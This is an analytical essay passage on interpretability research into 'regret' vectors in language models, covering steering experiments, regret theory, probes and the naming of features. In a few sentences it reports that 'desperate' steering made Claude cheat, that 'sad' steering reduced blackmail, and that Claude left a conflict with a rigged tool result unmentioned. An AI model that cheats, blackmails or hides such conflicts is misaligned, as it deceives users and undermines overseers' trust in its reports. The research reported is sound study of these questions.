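| "Regretful" | 75% | 10% | 65 points |

Here, adding the "sorry" vector makes the model correct the most errors, but only because the model gives in more often, whether or not the user is right. "Regretful" is the only vector that makes the model better at distinguishing valid from mistaken criticism. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, the researchers would need about 150 wrong answers per condition, and many more to detect smaller differences.

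The "regretful" vector will probably overlap with the generic negative vector. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, removing the shared part leaves 0.6 of the "regretful" vector's length, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The researchers could scale this remainder back to full length and repeat the test. If the benefit disappears, it probably came from the unpleasantness that both vectors represent.

Researchers should also base the steering strength on the model's ordinary behaviour. The "regretful" projection may be higher after a real mistake is revealed than in a conversation where the answer was right. Adding the difference where there was no mistake would test whether a change of that size is enough to alter behaviour. Subtracting it after a real mistake would test whether the model normally relies on it, provided that subtracting the same amount along the control vectors has less effect. If the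 model then apologises less but still corrects its errors, the direction affects how it talks about mistakes but not whether it fixes them.

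## Distinguishing regret from disappointment, guilt and error detection

Steering with a "regretful" vector would show how the vector affects the model's behavior, but not whether it responds to situations that call for regret. In Claude, "regretful" and "guilty" fall into the same cluster, and a user's correction could activate either of them, or just a signal that two statements conflict. Telling these explanations apart requires situations in which each would lead to different activations. Psychologists have used simple gambles to create such situations for people, and their designs would work for language models with few changes.

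### What each signal should respond to

Economists gave regret a mathematical form in 1982. Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that the value of an outcome depends partly on what the rejected option would have brought. In Loomes and Sugden's version:

experienced value = value of the result + R(value of the result − value of the forgone result)

The function R is negative when the forgone result was better and positive when it was worse. If R were proportional to the difference between the two results, people would choose exactly as standard theory predicts. Regret theory predicts different choices because large differences count more than proportionally.

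The formula takes it for granted that the person chose. Psychologists later made this explicit. *Understanding Others' Regret*, a brain-imaging study, lists two conditions for regret: the person feels responsible for the decision, and an option they rejected would have turned out better. This suggests the following working definitions:

- Regret is the best forgone outcome minus the obtained outcome, provided that the agent chose.
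- Disappointment is the expected outcome minus the obtained outcome.
- Guilt depends on harm or wrongdoing, whatever the agent gained.
- Error detection depends on a contradiction, such as evidence against an earlier statement.

Suppose option A pays 20 or 60 with equal chance, so its expected payout is 40. It pays 20.

| Who picked A | Option B would have paid | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
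| The player | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| The player | 0 | 20 | None (relief of 20) |
| A computer | 100 | 20 | Weaker, though the difference is still 80 |

The example would involve guilt if A's low payout cost another player money, and error detection if the player had announced a win of 60 and someone pointed out that it was 20. Neither change would affect the payouts in the table.

The last row is the most debatable. On Richardson's broad account, a player could fully regret a result that a computer picked, since it is still worse than a possible alternative. The prediction is therefore only that regret is weaker when the player doesn't make the choice.

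### Gambling with and without a choice

In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004) asked people to pick one of two wheels of fortune, each of which could win or lose 50 or 200 French francs. In some rounds they saw only the result of their own wheel, and in others they saw the results of both wheels. They then rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy).

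The 18 healthy participants were roughly indifferent to losing 50 when the wheel they had rejected lost 200, but the same loss felt very bad when that wheel won 200. Even winning 50 could make them unhappy if the rejected wheel had won more. Missing out on 200 felt worse when it was on the rejected wheel (regret) than when it was on their own wheel (disappointment).

Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, preferred winning to losing, but the other wheel's result made no difference to their ratings. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes responded much like the healthy participants. Camille and colleagues conclude that regret and disappointment involve distinct neural processes. That may be right, but five patients is a very small sample, and their disappointment after a loss was too weak to be statistically significant.

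The healthy participants won 367 francs on average, while the orbitofrontal patients lost 110. This gap is weak evidence that regret improves decisions. To give people enough bad outcomes, the researchers had arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often. The patients chose by expected value, which is usually sensible and backfired only because of this arrangement.

Everyone in that experiment made their own choices. Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and its avoidance*, added rounds in which a computer picked the wheel at random and the participant merely pressed the matching button. Fifteen people played 192 rounds in a brain scanner, divided equally between four conditions:

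| | Own wheel's result shown | Both results shown |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses | 48 | 48 |
| Computer chooses | 48 | 48 |

When participants had chosen and saw both results, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus increased with regret. Disappointment went with activity in other areas, including the middle temporal gyrus and the brainstem. (The researchers measured it against the better result on the same wheel, which would give 40 instead of 20 in the example above.)

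Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing reward, differed between wins and losses only when participants, rather than a computer, had made the choice. Coricelli and colleagues restricted their later analyses of outcomes to those rounds, so they don't report whether the regret signal itself weakens when a computer chooses. That comparison would matter most for a language model. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review, describes another study in which the amygdala responded more strongly to regret-related outcomes when people were more responsible for them.

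The participants' choices also separated regret from disappointment. Suppose option A pays 20 or 60, and option B pays 0 or 100 with equal chance. Someone who wants to avoid disappointment should prefer A, because its bad result is only 40 below its good one, compared with 100 for B. Someone who wants to avoid regret should prefer B, because the worst regret after choosing B is 60 (B pays 0 and A would have paid 60), compared with 80 after choosing A (A pays 20 and B would have paid 100).

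When participants knew they would see only the result of the option they chose, their choices reflected expected value and the avoidance of disappointment. When they knew they would also see the result of the option they rejected, their choices still reflected expected value, but also the avoidance of regret, and disappointment no longer had a significant effect.

A regret signal in a language model should contain information about the alternative that was not chosen. In *The Road Not Taken*, when an expected reward failed to appear, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats represented the rat's current location less strongly and then briefly represented the other place where it could have found food. The researchers interpret the first change as disappointment and the second as regret. The second could also be planning for the next attempt, but either way the activity contained information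 about the alternative.

### What the Llama 2 task leaves fixed

In their regret study with Llama 2, Cui and colleagues varied the evidence but not the choice or the forgone outcome. Llama always gave the first answer itself, and the true answer always contradicted it. The collected responses are therefore consistent with both regret and error acknowledgement.

The fake evidence also makes regret harder to distinguish, because it gives the model an excuse for its answer. A person who said "Sydney" because of a seemingly reliable report might feel more misled than regretful.

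The task would be more informative if Llama chose one of two reports to read before answering, and its answer always turned out to be wrong. Llama would then see the other report, which would contain either the right answer or the same mistake. The contradiction would be identical in both cases, but Llama would have a reason to regret its choice only if the other report contained the right answer.

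### Reward neurons and prediction error

Language models may already contain a signal that compares outcomes with expectations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in models solving mathematics and other problems. Like Cui and colleagues, they use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the hidden state.

They first trained a probe to estimate the value of a partial solution, meaning the probability that the model would reach a correct answer from there. They then removed the probe's inputs with the smallest weights. The probe still worked about as well with less than 1% of its inputs, and they call the remaining ones value neurons.

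The value neurons predict success only moderately well before the model starts to write. Their average AUROC across four models and two sets of problems was 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both sets. At the end of a response, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

To test whether models need these coordinates, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These are the accuracies for layer 2:

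| Test | Type | Unaltered | Value neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

When Xu and colleagues zeroed the selected coordinates, accuracy on MATH500 fell to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random coordinates. Unlike the interventions on Llama 2's regret coordinates, these interventions changed a running model. The effect is large, but it may not be specific to reward. A solution to a mathematics problem is much longer than the name of a person or place, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mention two other possible confounds: a probe trained on different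 solutions might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large values.

Their second group, "dopamine neurons", is more relevant to regret. The name comes from brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. The researchers divided each solution into paragraphs, had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the share of correct endings as that point's value. The prediction error for a paragraph is, apart from a negligible discount:

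δ = value after the paragraph − value before it

If a clever step raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, δ is +0.5. The researchers trained a second probe to predict δ and again found that a small share of the coordinates was enough. In their examples, coordinate 1517 in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But they used only paragraphs where δ was above 0.3 or below −0.3, so the result may not hold for smaller surprises.

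This signal is much closer to disappointment than to regret. In the gambling example, A is worth 40 before it pays and 20 afterwards, so δ is −20, which is disappointment with the sign reversed. The calculation doesn't include what B would have paid.

The same is true within a solution. Suppose a model tries algebra, and its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Then δ is −0.5 whether geometry would have led to a chance of 0.95 or 0.1. In the first case the regret is 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, and in the second algebra was the better choice.

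Xu and colleagues' method could be extended to test for regret. In one experiment, they had the model write four candidates for the next paragraph and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random pick. The rejected candidates are forgone options whose value the researchers could measure. They could later show the model a rejected candidate and check whether any coordinates respond to its value when δ is the same. A positive result would not be enough to show emotion, because comparison with forgone options can improve learning without it.

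A behavioural experiment has already varied both choice and forgone outcomes. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early Claude model play slot machines, and fitted a simple learning rule to its choices:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payout − old estimate)

When Claude saw only its own payouts, its learning rate was 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones. If it expected $0.25 from a machine, a payout of $0.50 would raise its estimate to about $0.47, while a payout of zero would lower it only to about $0.23. The bias reversed for the machine Claude had rejected, where it learned more from bad results than from good ones. The bias disappeared when the prompt described someone else as playing.

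Claude's learning therefore depended on who had chosen and on the alternative's outcome, as regret does. But one might expect regret to make it hard to ignore that the other machine would have won, and Claude's biases went in the opposite direction. Schubert and colleagues note that people show the same biases in this task. Since people do feel regret, the biases don't rule it out, but they are poor evidence for it.

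### Responsibility and control in hidden states

Regret also requires the model to represent who was responsible. Appraisal theory, a major theory of emotion in psychology, holds that emotions arise from judgements about an event, including how pleasant it is and who caused it. Someone who loses a friend's book might feel guilty if they left it on a train, and angry if a thief took it.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for these judgements in hidden states. They used a collection of 6,800 short descriptions of real events. The writers of the descriptions had named the emotion they felt and rated the event from 1 to 5 on questions such as their own responsibility and control. The 13 emotion labels include guilt and shame but not regret.

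Ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters chose the writer's label around 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% or 8% for guessing. The researchers kept only the examples that a model had labelled correctly, which probably makes the results tidier. For Llama 3.2 1B, they trained a linear probe to predict each rating from the hidden state at the last token. The ratings were hard to predict from early layers, and the probes stopped improving after layer 10 of 16.

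They then steered the model with the probes' directions. They first removed the part of each direction that the others could account for, because the ratings are related. At layer 9, reducing "other-agency", the judgement that someone else caused the event, made the model answer "guilt" more often, and increasing it produced more "anger". Increasing pleasantness while reducing other-agency led to "pride". The shifts made little psychological sense in the early layers and were small in the late ones.

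These results fit appraisal theory well, but low other-agency doesn't imply personal responsibility, since an event such as a storm may be nobody's doing. The model was also labelling a writer's emotion rather than reacting to its own choice. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only correlate with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals.

Models can also do badly when asked about responsibility directly. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), Llama 3's ratings of who was accountable didn't differ significantly between emotions. Ratings by o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model), Gemma and Mistral did differ, but these three models still didn't reliably match emotions with the right kind of accountability.

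*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied responsibility in more detail. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader picks one despite knowing that people are cleaning it. Models rated how responsible and blameworthy each character was. Since the characters differ in what they knew and decided, a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the story involves blame.

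The researchers trained probes for five properties in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on kinds of story the probes had not been trained on. In the larger models, the probes' accuracy approached 90% for intention (whether the character acted deliberately) and obligation (whether they had a duty to prevent the harm), compared with 50% for guessing. Results for voluntariness (whether they acted freely) and controllability (whether they could have prevented the outcome) varied more between models.

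Steering showed a similar pattern. For each combination of model, property and type of judgement, the researchers tested whether strengthening the property raised the responsibility or blame the model assigned to the character, and whether weakening it lowered them. To pass, the effect also had to be larger than the effects of both a random direction and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. About 60% of the way through the models, 33 of 50 combinations passed, compared with 9 in the last layer. Combinations involving controllability passed least often.

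This result is discouraging for detecting regret, because obligation, one of the two best-represented properties, matters mainly for guilt. Regret depends more on voluntariness (having acted freely) and controllability (having been able to do otherwise). The probes also read the hidden state after the model had reasoned in writing, so they may partly detect conclusions it had already written down, such as "the general did not know". Yu and colleagues asked about characters in stories, so it is unclear whether a model represents its own choices in the same way.

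### A factorial test

Researchers could adapt the gambling experiments to give a language model real choices. In each round, the model picks one of two wheels, or a computer picks for it. The researchers set the payouts afterwards, so that the selected wheel always pays 20 instead of the 40 the model expected. The other wheel would have paid 100 or 0. In half of the rounds, the researchers tell the model beforehand that a low payout on the selected wheel will also make another player lose 50.

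Crossing these three factors gives eight conditions. The table shows how strongly each kind of signal should respond.

| Who picked | Other wheel | Harm | Regret | Guilt | Disappointment | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 | No | High | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Model | 0 | No | Low | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Model | 100 | Yes | High | High | Moderate | Low |
| Model | 0 | Yes | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
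| Computer | 100 | No | Weak | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Computer | 0 | No | Low | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Computer | 100 | Yes | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Low |
| Computer | 0 | Yes | Low | Weak | Moderate | Low |

The columns for regret and guilt are idealised, because a model that cares about the other player could also regret the harm, since a harmless wheel would have been the better choice. The rounds without harm therefore test regret most cleanly.

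In those rounds, the most informative number is how much more the forgone payout matters when the model chose:

(model, 100 − model, 0) − (computer, 100 − computer, 0)

If the average projections onto a "regretful" vector were 5, 1, 2 and 1, the result would be (5 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 3, as expected for regret. A general signal for bad news might give 4, 1, 4 and 1, for a result of zero. A probe that reacted only to the number 100, or to the words "you chose", would also score zero if the two effects added up. The comparison therefore removes much of the lexical confound, but the researchers should also vary the payouts and the wording.

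Disappointment and error detection should not differ between the eight conditions, so isolating them requires two more tests. In the first, the selected wheel guarantees 20, so disappointment should fall from 20 to zero while regret stays the same. In the second, the user corrects a trivial mistake by the model, such as calling a green wheel blue, which should raise error detection but not regret, disappointment or guilt.

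Every message should end with the same sentence, and the researchers should read the hidden state at the colon before the Assistant's reply. They could run the experiment with the "regretful", "guilty" and "disappointed" vectors together to see whether each follows its own column. If all three follow the same column, their different names mean little in this setting.

The model's choices provide a separate test that doesn't require vectors. Researchers could offer it the choice between a wheel that pays 20 or 60 and one that pays 0 or 100, and vary only whether they say they will reveal the other wheel's result. A model that anticipates regret should choose the second wheel more often when told it will see both results. One that maximises expected value should choose it equally often either way.

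## Whether human emotion words are the right labels

Even if the "regretful" vector passed such a test, its name would still come from the people who wrote the prompt for the stories, not from the model's hidden states. The name also suggests motives, feelings and behaviour that researchers may not have tested for.

### How a direction gets its name

Sofroniew and colleagues put the word "regretful" into a prompt, collected 1,200 stories, and calculated a vector from them. The calculation would have returned a vector for any other word too, and they note that the method could extract concepts that hardly apply to a language model, such as hunger or physical soreness. Their list of 171 words already includes "sleepy", "tired" and "worn out". Claude doesn't sleep, so the "sleepy" vector presumably represents what Claude has learned about sleepy characters, and the method gives no reason to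 interpret the "regretful" vector differently.

The method produces a vector even for a bad name, because the averages of any two sets of texts differ at least slightly. If someone split the "regretful" stories into two random halves and called them "regret A" and "regret B", subtracting the averages would give a vector for each half. These vectors would be short and would fail on new stories, since only chance distinguishes the halves. Testing on new texts therefore exposes meaningless names, but not names that are nearly right. For example, if most of the regretful characters are thinking about the past, "looking back" might fit new stories about as well as "regretful".

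Sofroniew and colleagues focus on emotions because Claude, as the Assistant, often expresses enthusiasm or concern but rarely mentions bodily states. They don't claim that emotion vectors are special because they exist. Using what the Assistant expresses to distinguish "desperate" from "sleepy" is sensible, but it makes the label depend on evidence of how the model uses the vector, and there is very little such evidence for "regretful".

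Researchers can also look for structure before choosing names for it. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), AI models compared short emotional videos three at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers gave them no emotion categories or other criteria, and inferred the dimensions from their choices. But a prompt told the model that it was an expert in analysing emotions, which encouraged it to sort by emotion. Someone also still has to name the dimensions.

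### Automatic labels

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that break hidden states into features, postpone the naming in a similar way. For a hidden state h, a sparse autoencoder computes a long list of activations, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild h:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each fᵢ is the activation of one "feature", dᵢ is that feature's fixed direction, and ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise

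loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to use few features at once. Suppose c is zero and only two features are active, with directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0) and activations 3 and 1. Then ĥ is (1.8, 1, 2.4). If h is (2, 1, 2.4), the squared error is 0.04, and with λ = 0.1 the activity penalty is 0.4.

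The autoencoder is trained without emotion labels, so any feature it learns for regret is there because it helps rebuild hidden states. The features have numbers instead of names, and people or language models usually name them by looking at the texts that activate them most.

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one for regret in GPT-2 Small. It is feature 1604 in an autoencoder that Joseph Bloom trained on the hidden states entering layer 6. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "expressions of regret", and GPT-4o mini labelled it "expressions of regret and remorse". To produce each label, the model was given tokens with the feature's activation on each one and wrote a short phrase that fitted them. The agreement between the labels is only weak confirmation that they are right, because both models summarised the same kind of evidence and neither had to show that its phrase fitted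 better than the alternatives.

Another possibility is that the feature partly detects the word "regret" and helps to complete it. Among the tokens it makes more likely, the top four are "fully", "ful", "fulness" and "FUL", ahead of "regrets" and "regret", and "ting" is also in the top ten. After the token "regret", these endings would produce "regretfully", "regretful", "regretfulness" and "regretting".

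"Apology wording" is a third possible label. These invented sentences show where the feature should be active under each interpretation.

| Text | The word "regret" | Apology wording | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I regret nothing." | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "Sorry for the slow reply." | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| "If only I had taken the earlier train." | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
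| "I regret what I said, and I apologise." | Active | Active | Active |

If most of the feature's top texts resembled the last sentence, all three labels would fit the evidence equally well, and a language model could choose any of them. Choosing between them would require testing the feature on sentences like the first three. Until someone does that, "expressions of regret" is a useful search term for feature 1604, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-2 represents regret.

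### From activation back to emotion

Brain imaging has a similar problem. In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack criticised a common argument called reverse inference. Researchers observe activity in a brain region, note that earlier studies found activity there in frightened people, and conclude that their own participants were afraid. But the amygdala, for example, responds to rewards and novelty as well as to threats. How strongly its activity indicates fear depends on how often it is active without fear.

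Bayes' theorem makes this precise. For a "regretful" vector,

P(regret | active) = P(active | regret) × P(regret) / P(active)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies follow events that call for regret, and that the vector is active in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It is then active in 45 of those replies and 95 others, so only 32% of the replies in which it is active (45 / 140) follow such events. If the false alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, the figure would be 83%. A researcher who tested the vector only on regretful texts would get the same 90% in both cases.

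The same caution applies to inferring regret from an active "regretful" vector. Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions should make the vector better at distinguishing regret from the other emotions on the list, but it may still respond to things that aren't on the list, such as politeness or noticing a contradiction.

Unlike researchers who scan brains, those who study language models can easily run a model on millions of texts to count false alarms, and can alter a vector precisely to see what changes. But altering a vector doesn't settle which label is right. For example, "urgency" could still be a better label for the "desperate" vector.

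### Two functions of emotion

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross make a different objection. They think the Claude study found representations of emotion concepts, and that calling these "functional emotions" goes too far. In their view, emotions have two core functions: interpreting a situation in context, and reorganising how a person processes information in response. When people are afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the emotion, not as its consequences.

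They find partial support for the first function, since Claude's emotion vectors respond flexibly to what is happening in a conversation. But they are troubled that each emotion has one consistent vector. They cite a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies that found discrete emotions did not consistently or specifically activate distinct regions. Later work found that the brain's representations of emotion are widely distributed and vary between people and between occasions. They conclude that a consistent vector for fear looks more like "a learned semantic representation than a flexible emotional process".

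That conclusion is plausible, but the consistency of the vectors is poor evidence for it. Averaging produces one vector per word, however much the examples vary. If one fearful story had the hidden state (4, 0) and another had (0, 4), their average would be (2, 2), which doesn't closely resemble either. A study of one model also can't show variation between individuals, and an emotion vector spans thousands of coordinates, so it isn't the counterpart of a single brain region. Claude's use of the same vectors for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters is better evidence, because one would expect that of a concept.

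Sofroniew and colleagues see some resemblance to the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that people construct emotions partly from learned concepts. Goldenberg and Gross cite the main book on that theory. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how much a system has to do before "emotion" is the right word than about what is in Claude.

Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence on the second function mixed, but their argument is more negative than that. They write that Claude's representations don't narrow attention, accelerate decisions or shift motivation, and that the computation for each token has a fixed structure. A fixed structure doesn't rule out such changes, because how much a transformer attends to each earlier token depends on its hidden states, so an emotion vector could alter what later layers read. A model can also change how long it spends on a decision by changing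 the length of its reasoning. The Claude study mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, so it left these effects largely untested.

In transcripts from Claude's training, the "unsettled" vector was active where Claude repeatedly checked its answers. This activity could reflect an emotion-like change in processing, or it could just be a response to phrases such as "I keep second-guessing myself".

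Researchers who steer a model toward regret after a correction could also measure how much it attends to its earlier mistake over the next few answers, and how many tokens it uses for checking. A lasting increase in both, compared with the control vectors, would be close to the evidence that Goldenberg and Gross ask for. The two psychologists don't require a body or conscious feeling. They accept that a threatened group can have a collective fear because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up, even though the fear isn't in any one person.

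### What a label predicts

Defenders of the term "functional emotions" point out that it makes no claim about feeling. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares the term to "memory" in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*. People have an experience when they remember something, but nobody thinks a laptop has one when it retrieves a picture from its memory. Rust still thinks a different word would probably prevent confusion, though she finds it hard to suggest a better one.

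Comparing "functional emotion" to a laptop's "memory" addresses the objection that the term implies feeling, but not Goldenberg and Gross's objection, which is about function. A laptop's memory stores and retrieves information, as the functional definition of memory requires. It is still disputed whether Claude's emotion vectors do what a functional definition of emotion requires.

A better defence of the human labels is that they help to predict behaviour. Someone who knew only the vectors' names would probably have guessed that "desperate" makes Claude cheat more than "calm" does. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that their vectors affect the model as we would expect the emotions to affect a person. But few people would have predicted that steering towards "sad" reduces blackmail. It is also easy to find a human explanation once the result is known.

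In a fairer test, people would predict from the vectors' names alone whether each of 40 interventions would increase or decrease some behaviour. One group would see the emotion words, a second would see neutral descriptions such as "few options left", and a third would see the emotion words assigned to the wrong vectors. If the groups got 33, 26 and 20 right, the emotion words would be giving people information that the neutral descriptions lack. If the first two groups both got 33, the neutral descriptions would be just as good and would imply less.

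The evidence for the desperation label gives little support to the regret label. The other vectors' success suggests that the same procedure captured something like the concept of regret, but not that the regret vector makes the Assistant behave regretfully, because each emotion label implies different behavior. Goldenberg and Gross mention that guilt motivates people to repair the harm, whereas regret should presumably make a model reconsider its choice and choose differently next time. Without an experiment that tests this, "regretful" describes the stories well but is only a guess about what the vector does. The label is even less well supported for the Llama 2 coordinates, because it came from a single word.

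### Neutral names and new words

One alternative is to describe what a vector responds to without using an emotion word. Sofroniew and colleagues give several examples from Claude's training where this seems to work well. The descriptions in the last column are suggestions.

| Vector | What was happening | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | Claude refused to help design features that exploit children | Objection to harm |
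| Frustrated | A program didn't format a list as the task required | Failed action |
| Panicked | Claude counted 21 customers, but the document said 20 | Conflicting data |
| Hysterical | Claude kept recounting words after its "final" answer | Repeated checking |

"Panicked" covers more of the vector's activations than "conflicting data" does, though it fits some of them badly. It sounds absurd for a discrepancy of one customer, where "conflicting data" is more informative, but the researchers picked cases like this one because they were interesting. Most of the strong activations in the training transcripts occurred where Claude was reading about an emotional situation or writing in an emotional tone, for example in a role-play. The vector also responds to a panicking character in a story, which "conflicting data" would describe poorly.

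The same trade-off would apply to regret. A neutral label such as "earlier statement contradicted" might describe the "regretful" vector well after a user's correction, but not in a story about someone who never visited a friend. The neutral label would be better if the vector were active only after corrections, but "regret" would be a reasonable summary if it were active in both cases.

A more radical option is to invent words for functions that have no close human equivalent. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude look for loopholes while its writing stayed calm, which isn't how most desperate people behave. A new word for this would carry fewer assumptions. But the same vector also represents desperate people in stories, and no one has shown that the two uses depend on separate mechanisms. If they share one, a new word would hide that connection. Neutral and invented names can also be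 wrong, because even a technical-sounding name like "persistence under constraint" is a hypothesis about what the vector does.

### Letting the model choose the words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to avoid fixed labels altogether. They use two copies of a language model. The first receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second, and the researchers measure success as

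variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the hidden states)

The score is 0 if the second copy always outputs the average hidden state and 1 if it rebuilds every state perfectly. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody gives the system a list of emotions, so the word "regret" would appear in a description only if the first copy generated it without being given it. But that copy learned its vocabulary from human writing. Before the main training, the researchers also trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the style of those summaries persisted. If Claude tends to summarise a corrected answer as "the assistant expresses regret", the system may describe the hidden state the same way.

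Training does little to correct the choice of emotion word. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly. Replacing "regret" with "remorse" or "apology" would probably make little difference too, so a good score can't show that "regret" was the right word.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. But they could check only claims about the text. They have no direct way to check claims about the model, such as "The Assistant regrets its answer."

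One of their examples shows how a single word could mislead. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. At the answer token, the descriptions referred to deception and to an awareness that something was incorrect. Because these references did not appear at earlier tokens, the researchers concluded that Claude was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The word "regret" in a description would need the same scrutiny.

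The method is more promising as a way to test labels. In another experiment, Claude usually gave an even number when the system prompt rewarded even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a hidden state from that prompt. They rebuilt hidden states from both versions and added the difference to the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. Someone could similarly change "regrets its answer" to "apologises politely" and see whether Claude checks its later answers less. If it checked them just as much, there would be little reason to prefer "regret" in that description.

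### How to word a claim

The Associated Press Stylebook, which many journalists follow, advises against language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, as Meir reports in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. When its editors repeated this advice in September 2026, people reacted angrily online, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies*. The advice is sensible for headlines, but researchers need emotion words to say which concept they studied, and writing that "Claude represents the character's regret" doesn't imply that Claude regrets anything.

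It is safer to match the wording to the experiment:

| What the researchers did | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Averaged hidden states over stories | "A vector derived from stories about regretful characters" |
| Had a language model name a feature | "A feature that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 'expressions of regret'" |
| Found that a vector distinguishes regret from guilt, disappointment and error in new texts | "A representation of the concept of regret" |
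| Added the vector and counted apologies | "Adding the 'regretful' vector made the model apologise more often" |
| Removed the vector's natural rise after a mistake, which reduced later checking | "A regret-related representation contributed to the model's caution" |

A few habits would prevent most misunderstandings:

- Put the names of vectors in quotation marks, and say who or what chose them.
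- State the model, the layer and the token, and whose emotion the text describes.
- Name the closest rival label and the test that ruled it out. If there was no such test, say so.
- Use "regrets" as a verb for a model only when quoting someone, because readers will take it to include feeling.

Under these rules, "Llama 2 has regret neurons" would become "Overwriting certain groups of last-layer coordinates made a probe worse at distinguishing the token 'regret' from tokens in the model's first answers."
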